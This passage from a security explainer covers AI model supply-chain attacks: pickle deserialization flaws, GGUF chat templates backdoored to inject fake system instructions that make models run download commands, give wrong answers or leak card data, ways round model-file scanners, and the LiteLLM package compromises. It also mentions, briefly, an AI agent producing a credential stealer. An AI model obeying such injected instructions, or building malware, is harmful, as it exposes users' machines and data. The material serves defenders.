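Pickle is also used outside model files. LeRobot is a robotics library from Hugging Face, which also developed safetensors. It can run a robot's model on a separate, more powerful computer. The robot sends its observations to a program there called the policy server, which runs the model and sends back the robot's next movements. LeRobot used pickle to unpack the messages at both ends, without checking who had sent them or encrypting the connection.

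The result was CVE-2026-25874, which let anyone who could reach the policy server over the network run code there by sending it a malicious message. The robot's side had the same weakness. MITRE's official record, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), lists all versions through 0.5.1 as affected. It gives a score of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, which isn't strictly comparable with PyTorch's 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. On 24 April 2026, a day after the record appeared, CISA noted that someone had published a working demonstration of the attack and that attackers could automate it.

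The MITRE record doesn't name a fixed version. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists versions before 0.6.0 as affected, which implies that 0.6.0 contains the fix. An operator should confirm this in the project's release notes and, until then, keep the policy server off any network that strangers can reach.

LeRobot counts as a flawed component, not a malicious or hijacked one. No one had tampered with the library or with any model, and a team that used only safetensors files was just as exposed as everyone else. Checking downloaded files for pickle is therefore not enough. Someone also has to check whether the platform's own programs use pickle to exchange data.

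### An order of preference

If an untrusted model is available in several formats, choosing among them in the following order reduces the chance that loading it runs the author's code. Whatever the format, the loading software should be up to date, and the first load should happen in an isolated container without credentials or internet access.

1. **Safetensors with a built-in architecture.** The loading library already contains the code for the model, and trust_remote_code stays off. The remaining danger is an error in the software that reads the files.
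2. **ONNX with standard operations only.** The file describes a computation but can't call Python functions. If the model needs a library of custom operations, the team should treat that library as it would any other program from a stranger.
3. **A PyTorch pickle file, converted to safetensors.** The team loads the file once with weights_only=True in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, saves the weights as safetensors, and throws the container away. A malicious file that breaks the restricted loader could still change the weights, but it can't put function calls into the new file.
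4. **A Keras file in safe mode.** The .keras format is a better choice than the older .h5. Keras ranks below PyTorch here mainly because its files describe the architecture as well as the weights, so the loader has more to interpret. The difference is small, and a team that knows Keras well might reasonably reverse the two.
5. **A model that needs its own Python files.** The author's code will certainly run, so someone has to read it first and pin the exact commit. The model should stay in a restricted container afterwards, since the code continues to run whenever the model answers a request.
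6. **A pickle file that loads only without restrictions.** An error message from weights_only=True may simply mean that the file contains an unusual but harmless object. It may also be the only warning the team gets. For production the insurer should choose another model or ask the publisher for a safetensors version. A researcher who must open the file should do so on a disposable machine and keep nothing from it that could run.

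## Checking GGUF files and chat templates

The insurer got its open model from a volunteer who had repackaged the files. This is common because labs usually publish full-precision weights, which are too large for many machines. Volunteers store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization, and publish the smaller model as a GGUF file. Programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio can run it on an ordinary computer.

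A GGUF file holds settings and numbers. Unlike a pickle file, it can't call functions when a program loads it. An attacker can still use a GGUF file to do harm by changing the instructions the model receives or by hiding a program in the file for someone to start later.

### What a GGUF file contains

The parts of a GGUF file come in a fixed order:

1. A header gives the version of the format and the number of entries in the two tables that follow.
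2. The metadata table lists the model's settings by name. It covers the architecture, the tokenizer and the chat template.
3. The tensor table lists the blocks of weights, called tensors, with the name, shape, number type and position of each.
4. Padding fills the gap up to the position where the weights may begin.
5. The weights make up the rest, which is nearly all of the file.

A program that loads the model looks up each tensor's position in the tensor table and reads only the bytes stored there. Düzgün found that real attackers have used both the chat template and the space after the last tensor.

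The program that reads the tables can also have memory errors. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes one in llama.cpp, scored 8.9 under CVSS 4.0. Operators need a build that includes the developers' fix.

### How a chat template can mislead a model

A chat template produces text with markers that show who wrote each part. When an employee asks the insurer's chatbot whether a policy covers a burst pipe, the template puts the insurer's standing instructions (the system message) first, then the employee's question, then the marker after which the model writes its answer. The template runs on every prompt, not just when the model is loaded (Elliott, 2026, *The Program You Never Read*).

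Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Legitimate templates need these, for example to list an agent's tools only when it has some. An attacker can add a condition that inserts an extra sentence into the standing instructions when the question contains a certain phrase. The model receives that sentence with nothing to distinguish it from the insurer's own instructions, and the chat window doesn't show it.

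An older kind of template attack ran code directly on the machine. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a Python library for running GGUF models, allowed this because it processed templates without restrictions (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw. The fix doesn't stop the newer attacks, because they use only ordinary template features and work through the model's output.

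### Programs hidden after the weights

Software that loads GGUF files ignores any data after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a whole program to a file and the model will still load and answer as before. The program runs only if something else extracts and starts it.

Nobody can do this with a safetensors file, because the loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly. But a safetensors model still needs a chat template, which is usually in a separate file in its repository, either tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. An attacker can alter that file just as easily.

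Researchers had hidden malware in models before, in laboratory work. EvilModel, a 2021 project, wrote it into the lowest bits of the weights, where small changes barely affect the model's answers. In July 2025 the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates, also in the laboratory.

### The Malspark scan

Düzgün, who publishes through the security project Malspark, scanned Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Of the 3,273,389 repositories, 226,310 had GGUF files. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review then removed security tests and research samples, leaving five malicious models from two accounts.

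Five is a minimum. A scan that doesn't download the weights can't find anything hidden inside them, as in EvilModel.

The first account, Mir2k, dates from 22 November. It published two "uncensored" models, meaning models altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows trojan called ollie after the last tensor. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, compression had removed the patterns scanners use to recognise a program.

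Both models had clean templates at first. On 26 November Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. Running the command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency, and it targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

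Someone who had pinned the first version would have kept the clean template, but the file would still have contained the trojan. Reading only the template before 26 November would have revealed nothing wrong. Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models such as Qwen4-27B, possibly to fill them once people started searching for those names.

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents with three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that this works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so what it would have installed is unknown.

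Of the 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 were of the Mir2k models. Düzgün's article treats the total as an upper limit on the number of victims, although its headline gives more than 2,400 victims. Loading a Mir2k model did no harm unless the user also ran the command it printed, and copies from before 26 November didn't print it. The number of infected machines is unknown.

Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories, as Faisal (2026) reported on 28 November in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* and Cornelißen confirmed the next day by querying the hub. But on 29 November, Ollama's public library still offered a copy of the timdedid model, and its page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen used the hash to establish that the file was identical. A takedown also leaves existing copies in place, so a company that may have downloaded one of these models has to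 search its own servers, caches and internal storage.

### How well poisoned templates work

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models follow hidden instructions, which the scan didn't do. They tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their templates inserted an instruction only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, a poisoned template produced exactly the same text as the original.

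They tested each model under four conditions: with the original or the poisoned template, and with or without the trigger phrase. This shows whether the phrase or the poisoned template has any effect alone. In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely". The team asked 500 questions per condition. In the other tests, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker.

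| Hidden instruction | Original template, no phrase | Poisoned template with phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Answer incorrectly | 90% of answers correct | 15% of answers correct |
| Include a visible link | 0% of answers had the link | 90% |
| Include the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Include the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

On its own, either the phrase or the poisoned template changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points and never produced the link. Ordinary quality tests would therefore miss a poisoned template unless a tester used the phrase. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

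Results differed widely between models. With the trigger, Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B answered 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

They repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates stayed within about five percentage points of llama.cpp's on average. The Ollama result seems to conflict with *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026), which reports that Ollama can't use Jinja2 templates. If a GGUF file has no template in Ollama's own format, Ollama picks the closest match from its library, which should leave the poisoned template unused. Different versions or settings may explain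 the conflict. An operator shouldn't count on this substitution as a defence.

The evidence on agents is more mixed. In a small trial, a shopping agent sent the customer's fictitious card details to the attacker in all four purchases, then completed each order normally. It sent nothing in three tasks that didn't reach the checkout. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral 8B and 69% with GPT-OSS 20B, but only 19% with Qwen3 8B. The abstract's statement that none of the tested defences worked is slightly too strong. On a second test, one defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral from 83% to 36%, although the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

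Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### Checking the template

The insurer can read the template before it loads the model, using the tools in llama.cpp's *gguf-py* package, which display a file's settings. Web addresses, commands, and conditions that check for particular words in a user's message deserve suspicion. A reader may still miss an attack, because the poisoned templates in the study had fewer than ten added lines, in programs that can run to hundreds, and an attacker can encode the trigger phrase to make it unrecognisable. A demonstration on Hugging Face shows that a file can also contain two templates with nearly identical names, so that an inspection tool displays a harmless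 one while llama.cpp uses the other.

Comparing the template line by line with the one in the lab's repository is more dependable, because it reveals any added line, even one whose purpose is unclear. But honest publishers also change templates, for example to add safety rules, so someone still has to judge each difference. The comparison also depends on the original being trustworthy. One open-source checker on PyPI automates the comparison and marks any check it couldn't complete as "not evaluated", so that an incomplete result isn't mistaken for a clean one.

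The insurer can also ignore the template in the file and supply a reviewed one, using the `--chat-template-file` option in llama.cpp or the TEMPLATE setting in Ollama. The replacement has to suit the model, because wrong markers make its answers worse. The reviewed template protects only the servers that are set to use it, so a programmer who opens the same file in another program on a laptop may still get the poisoned one.

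### Checking the length and rebuilding the file

The insurer can check for an appended program by calculating where the file should end. If the weights begin 6 million bytes into the file, and the tensor stored farthest into the file ends 5,000 million bytes after that point, the file should be 5,006 million bytes long. If it is 5,018 million bytes long, it contains 12 million bytes that no loader will read, roughly the size of Mir2k's trojan with its filler. A few extra bytes of padding at the end are harmless.

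The length check would have exposed both Mir2k files on the day of upload, while their templates were still clean. It would have found nothing in the timdedid files, which had no hidden program. Düzgün showed in the laboratory that an attacker can enlarge the padding before the weights to several megabytes and hide data there. The length check misses this data because it starts from wherever the file's own tables place the weights.

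Rebuilding the file removes data from both places. A tool copies the settings and declared weights into a new file, with normal padding and nothing after the last tensor. Malspark's gguf-radar does this and can check a file without running the model. Cornelißen, who had not tested it, advises reading its code first and running it in isolation, because the project appeared only on 27 November. The insurer needs to record the rebuilt file's new hash, and the file still needs a sound chat template.

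If a model's weights are malicious, rebuilding the file without changing them can't repair the model. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper, demonstrates an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision but badly after conversion to GGUF. The insurer can avoid the volunteer's file by pinning the lab's safetensors version and converting it in-house. It then has to trust only the lab and the conversion software, but it should test the converted model, because tests of the original could miss this kind of attack.

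## Scanning model files and judging what the scan shows

Pickle files need a different kind of check from GGUF files. Even a harmless pickle file calls functions when loaded, so scanners try to tell harmful calls from harmless ones. Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploaded models: the open-source picklescan, scanners from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI, the antivirus program ClamAV, and VirusTotal, which passes each file to dozens of antivirus engines.

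Many publishers still use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

### How scanners reach a verdict

Most scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and check each function the file would import against a list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, flags any import on its list of forbidden functions (a denylist). Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, flags any import that is not on its list of permitted functions (an allowlist). Picklescan uses both kinds of list and marks functions on neither as suspicious, leaving the decision to the user. PyTorch's weights_only setting also uses an allowlist, but it blocks the file from loading instead of reporting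 on it.

ModelTracer, which Casey and colleagues developed, loads a model and records the requests it makes to the operating system, such as starting another program. This can reveal harmful behaviour whichever function the file calls. However, the test runs the file, so it needs an isolated machine, and malicious code can stay inactive when it detects a test environment. ModelTracer also depends on a denylist, in its case of operating-system requests. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) found in *ShadowPickle* that it missed code that only read a file and printed the contents, because ordinary reading and writing are not on the list.

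### Pickle data that scanners fail to read

Before a scanner can check any function, it has to find the pickle data and interpret it the way the loading software will. Liu and colleagues tested this with four scanners: picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, and the picklescan and Protect AI services on Hugging Face. They took a call that passes a command to the operating system, which is about the easiest thing for a scanner to detect, and packed it in each of the 22 ways they had found to make a library load pickle data. All four scanners missed it in 19 of the 22. Since the call was on every denylist, the scanners must have failed at the unpacking, for example of an archive inside another archive.

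The team also built nine kinds of irregular file that make a scanner stop with an error but that the loading library can still read. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.

Someone had already tried a similar method on Hugging Face. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models there that contained a reverse shell, and named the technique nullifAI. The malicious instructions came first in the pickle data and the data after them was damaged, so Python would run the malicious code before it reached the damage. Picklescan first checked whether the whole file was valid, so it reported an error without warning about the dangerous functions. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files, one intact and one damaged. Both created a text file when loaded, but picklescan flagged only the intact one.

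The two models also used different compression from what PyTorch expects, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason that Hugging Face had not flagged them. This compression also made them less dangerous, because PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the method than an attack on particular users. It reported them on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed picklescan to detect threats in damaged files.

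The responses to Liu and colleagues were less uniform. Protect AI improved its online scanner after some of the reports and paid a $6,000 bounty. Keras closed one of the loading paths in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a model server for PyTorch, regarded a similar path as an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one path in its NeMo library but postponed a decision on another for a year, because closing it would have made the software unusable. A scanner therefore has to cover loading paths that developers have no plans to close.

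### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

Suppose a denylist contains the Python function that runs text as code. A mathematics library may have a function that accepts a formula as text and passes it to the forbidden function to evaluate. A pickle file that names only the mathematics function contains no forbidden name, but loading it can still run the attacker's code. The scanner's developers can add the mathematics function to the list, but other functions call it, and libraries gain new functions with every release.

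The 133 functions that Liu and colleagues found are indirect routes of this kind. They come from Python's standard library and three common packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. The best of the four scanners, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of them even when each was in an ordinary pickle file, so unusual packaging could not have affected the result. Much of the search was automatic. A program picked out promising functions, and a language model wrote test files. Of the 108 files that passed an automatic check, 104 worked. Attackers can search in the same way, probably faster than a scanner's developers can extend a list by hand.

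Picklescan's known flaws since nullifAI include both functions it missed and files it did not read. Versions before 0.0.22 ignored pickle files with unusual extensions (CVE-2025-1889), according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* describes a parsing error that also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. The error appears to be one that Liu and colleagues found, and picklescan 0.0.27 corrected it. JFrog later found three more ways to bypass picklescan, and BeyondMachines advised users to install version 0.0.31 or later.

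Public records can lag far behind these corrections. Picklescan 0.0.30 added a missing function to its denylist (CVE-2025-71340), but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52617 · Picklescan · Picklescan* (2026) dates the public entry to 25 June 2026, when version 1.0.3 was already out. A team that updated its scanner only after a CVE alert would have used an incomplete denylist for months.

Three more CVEs followed in 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50468 · Picklescan · Picklescan* (2026) gives CVE-2026-53874, fixed in version 1.0.1, a severity of 9.8. The score can mislead, because the damage occurs when someone trusts the scan result and loads the file without restrictions, not when the scanner runs. Version 1.0.3 fixed CVE-2026-53875, and AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes another way around the denylist that affected every version before 1.0.4.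 Picklescan users therefore need at least 1.0.4. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-71353* recommends rescanning every model that an older version approved.

### When permitted functions become dangerous

An allowlist avoids the need to keep searching for bad functions, but it assumes that a permitted name still refers to the original function. Pradhan and colleagues tested that assumption and two simpler ones. They created 3,000 altered models by inserting harmless stand-ins for attacks into 1,000 popular models in three ways. One group called functions from little-known PyPI packages that can run commands. Another called a Python file supplied with the model. The third called a permitted function from Python's standard library, after the user had installed a package that replaced it with a malicious one. The team then ran five open-source tools on the altered models and on 3,000 harmless ones.

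| Tool | PyPI package: detected out of 1,000 | Supplied file: detected out of 1,000 | Replaced function: detected out of 1,000 | Harmless models flagged out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan 0.0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

Fickling detected every malicious model, but this means little because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. PyTorch's weights_only setting stopped 39 replaced functions, but only by accident. It rejected the way the altered file handled a dictionary, and after a small change to the attack it stopped none of them.

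The abstract's claim that the attacks evade ten scanners and four hubs is too broad. Two of the hubs, GitHub and ModelScope, have no model scanner, and the scanner on a third, OpenCSG, never examined the uploaded files. On Hugging Face, picklescan marked two of the three attacks as suspicious and missed only the replaced function, while the other four scanners missed all three.

That attack also requires the victim to install a package that replaces part of Python's standard library. Such a package is itself malicious and could do its damage without any model. The other two attacks work only if the user turns weights_only off. But model cards do ask users to do both. Of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories, 31 included a list of packages to install, and some honest publishers tell users to turn weights_only off. Pradhan and colleagues also wrote a check for whether a standard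 module comes from the folder where Python keeps added packages. With it, weights_only stopped all 3,000 altered models and flagged no additional harmless ones. They don't report that PyTorch has adopted the check.

### Tracing what a file would do

A scanner that looks only at function names is limited because harmless and malicious models can use the same function. Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, is useful to attackers, but the popular YOLO models for finding objects in images also need it during loading. PickleBall, a restricted loader that builds a separate allowlist for each library, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in a test by its developers, and 36 of the 51 were YOLO models.

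DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, considers how a file uses each function:

1. It lets PyTorch or another library open the file as usual, so that it finds the same pickle data as in normal use.
2. It takes over before the library interprets that data. It works through the routine instructions, but whenever the file would use something outside PyTorch's list of approved functions, DITTO records the step and puts a placeholder where the result would go.
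3. It discards every recorded step that has no connection with those placeholders, which shortens the record by 89% on average.
4. It gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the steps fit the rebuilding of a model.

For one malicious model from the hub, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two: importing the function that runs text as code, and calling it with text the attacker had written. For a YOLO model, the record showed getattr fetching an ordinary part of the network.

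Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed, out of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 seconds |
| picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 seconds |
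| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

These results are promising, but DITTO's developers also assembled the test files, and the malicious ones included two attacks they had devised. The results also depended on the language model, which by default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of these were demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The developers examined the 20 false alarms from three runs with the default model and found that in seven of them, the model's output gave reasons why the file was harmless but still classified it as malicious.

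An attacker can also write text into a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, which is not much evidence. DITTO would probably miss the replaced functions in the ShadowPickle test, because it treats PyTorch's approved functions as safe and assumes the user's machine is clean.

### How many alarms are real

When malicious files are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it flags only a small share of harmless files. Suppose a scanner checks the 226,310 GGUF repositories from the Malspark scan, catches the five malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Someone would then have to review about 2,268 alarms, of which only five, or about one in 450, are real.

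None of the pickle scanners in these tests reads GGUF files, but their false-positive rates illustrate how many false alarms a scan of the same number of repositories would raise: about 1,600 at DITTO's 0.7%, about 11,100 at ModelScan's 4.9%, and about 65,000 at picklescan's 28.7%.

These false-alarm rates depend on how researchers choose the harmless files and what they count as an alarm. Picklescan flagged none of the 3,000 harmless models in the ShadowPickle test, but Pradhan and colleagues had used Hugging Face's scanners, including picklescan, to confirm that those models were harmless. Qin and colleagues deliberately included files in their harmless set that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe or had not scanned. They also seem to have counted picklescan's warnings about unfamiliar functions as alarms, which Pradhan and colleagues apparently did not. A typical user's false-alarm rate is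 probably between 0% and 28.7%.

Qin and colleagues examined Hugging Face's own scan labels for 8,859 pickle files and found 5,840 marked safe, 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked unsafe. They inspected the 21 by hand, and all were harmless. An "unsafe" label still deserves attention, because the sample contained only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, where malicious files are presumably rarer than elsewhere. But a third of these popular files carried a caution, and Liu and colleagues warn that people soon stop reading warnings that appear so often.

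The five malicious repositories are only the ones that one tool found. If there were 500, a scanner that caught them all and had the same 1% error rate would raise about 2,760 alarms, of which 18% would be real. The true number is unknown, so nobody can say exactly how likely an alarm on the hub is to be real.

A company has far fewer models to scan than a hub does. If the insurer takes in 50 models a year, a 1% error rate means one false alarm every two years, and a 28.7% rate means about 14 a year, which a programmer can investigate. DITTO would need less than four minutes to scan all 50, so its slower speed hardly matters.

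### What scanning still prevents

Defenders can point out that most real attackers don't use the methods in these papers. Pradhan and colleagues also ran their tools on 85 malicious models that an earlier study had collected from Hugging Face. Picklescan and ModelScan, which had missed all 3,000 altered models, each caught 84 of the 85. Fickling and weights_only stopped all 85, while ModelTracer caught 63. These models mostly called well-known functions that every denylist contains.

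This is good evidence that scanning catches low-effort attacks, but a collection of known malicious models leaves out any that nobody has noticed, and it reflects the methods of past attackers. Several scanners are free, so an attacker can test a file and keep changing it until none of them flags it. Attackers can also avoid pickle, as the AI agent did with its second credential stealer in November 2026.

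A warning also has to reach the person who loads the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced the flagged model lxyuan/distilbert-student and found 24 models adapted from it and 82 apps on Hugging Face that used it. Five code repositories included it in container images for production. Someone who starts one of those images never visits the model's page, so they don't see the flag. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends scanning every model before deployment, which would catch a file that arrived inside an image or changed in storage.

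### Convert, isolate or refuse

The insurer can use the scan result to decide how much further work to do on a pickle file, but a clean result does not justify loading the file without restrictions.

| What the scan or the model card shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| No alarm, and the file loads with weights_only in a current PyTorch | Convert it to safetensors and use only the converted file |
| A warning about an unfamiliar function | Find out what the function does and what the file passes to it; if the model needs it, load the file in isolation |
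| An error, or no result | Treat the file as unscanned; ask for another format, or open it only on a disposable machine |
| A call that runs commands, contacts a server or reads unrelated files | Refuse the file, report it to the hub and find out whether anyone has loaded it |
| A request to install packages or switch off restricted loading | Check the packages and the reason first; refuse if the publisher gives no good reason |

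Scan errors need a separate rule because automated systems often treat a scan without an alarm as a pass. ModelScan failed to process a fifth of the files in the DITTO test, and picklescan reported only an error for the damaged nullifAI files.

Suppose an insurer wants a YOLO model that finds dents in photographs of cars. Picklescan flags getattr as dangerous, and PyTorch refuses to load the file with weights_only on. A programmer traces the call and sees that it fetches part of the network, as in other YOLO models. The alarm is probably false, but the file still won't load with weights_only on. The programmer can load it once without that setting in a container that has no credentials or internet access, export the model to ONNX, and delete the container. If the export fails, the model can stay in a restricted container that receives photographs and returns only the positions of dents. If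 the trace had shown getattr fetching a function that starts other programs, the insurer should have refused the file, however well the model performed.

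## Installing packages and images and checking who built them

The insurer installs its gateway and model server as Python packages or container images. A programmer can read the few Python files that come with a new model, but nobody at the insurer will read the whole gateway and every package it depends on, so the insurer has to trust whoever built them.

In 2026 attackers twice put malicious versions of the gateway LiteLLM on PyPI. In March they used a stolen publishing credential. In October they took control of LiteLLM's release pipeline, which then built and signed the malicious version.

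### March 2026: a stolen publishing credential

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool from the company Aqua that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. After an earlier break-in, which it disclosed on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua believes the attackers may have stolen the new credentials using an old one that still worked.

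On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used an Aqua service account to publish a malicious Trivy release. Boost Security Labs (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system. Projects that used one of those tags got the attackers' code without changing their settings, but projects that had pinned a commit hash did not.

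LiteLLM's pipeline used the Trivy scanner without pinning it. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), every step of the pipeline also ran in one shared environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Trivy could read these credentials, although it didn't need them.

On 24 March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official container image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies. The attack reached people who installed the package without pinning its version, including some who got it only as a dependency of an agent framework or MCP server.

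Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware disrupted his computer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that someone then used the project owner's account to close the public discussion of the attack, while hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. For a few hours, users could not rely on the project's GitHub page for a warning.

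Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available:

| Source | Time on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| The security company Snyk | About 3 hours | Not given |

Hnyk's figures come from Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, and Snyk's from Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the most credible source, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI also received its first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so if LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would have removed the packages before anyone had reported them. For checking old installations, the wider period that LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, is safer. The download counts include repeated installs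 by automated systems, so they are not counts of victims.

In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March releases may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. A few days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from the attack had leaked online. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

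### October 2026: a malicious release from the official pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system through which AI agents proposed code changes. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

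The attack then went as follows, according to Wang and to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026):

1. On 10 October the attacker entered the Agent Platform with the master key and found a GitHub access token. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
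2. The attacker used it to run automated jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories. The jobs sent out whatever secrets they could read, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker deleted the records of two of these runs minutes later.
3. The attacker tried to change the release pipeline through the normal approval process and failed. On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, they used the owner's token to override the protection. The pipeline now took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a look-alike of the genuine BerriAI/litellm.
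4. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.
5. The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI at about 11:39 and the matching container images at 11:46.

Two-factor login did not stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check. Until that week, a stricter rule had required releases to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed it so it could publish fixes more often. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, although that would have left another conspicuous entry in the logs.

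Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the malware at 12:06, 27 minutes after the upload. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to the registry. The affected image tags included "latest" and "main-stable", so the official image, which had been safe in March, was malicious too.

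The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense, which Wiz calls LLMjacking. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

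Both attacks probably depended on a credential that its owner knew was exposed. Aqua had replaced its credentials over several days, and LiteLLM had marked its master key for revocation but then overlooked it. In both cases, an automated tool had access to far more powerful credentials than its job required. The insurer also has tools like these, such as the system that builds its container images. An attacker who controls one of them does not need to find a flaw in the gateway.

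### Code that runs whenever Python starts

A Python package usually runs only when a program imports it (loads it for use). Two Python features let an installed package run sooner.

When Python starts, it looks in site-packages, the folder where it keeps installed packages, for files ending in .pth. These files normally list more folders to search for packages, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with "import". Python also tries to load a module called sitecustomize, which administrators can use for local settings. If a malicious package puts either kind of file in the folder, its code runs every time Python starts in that environment, whatever program is running.

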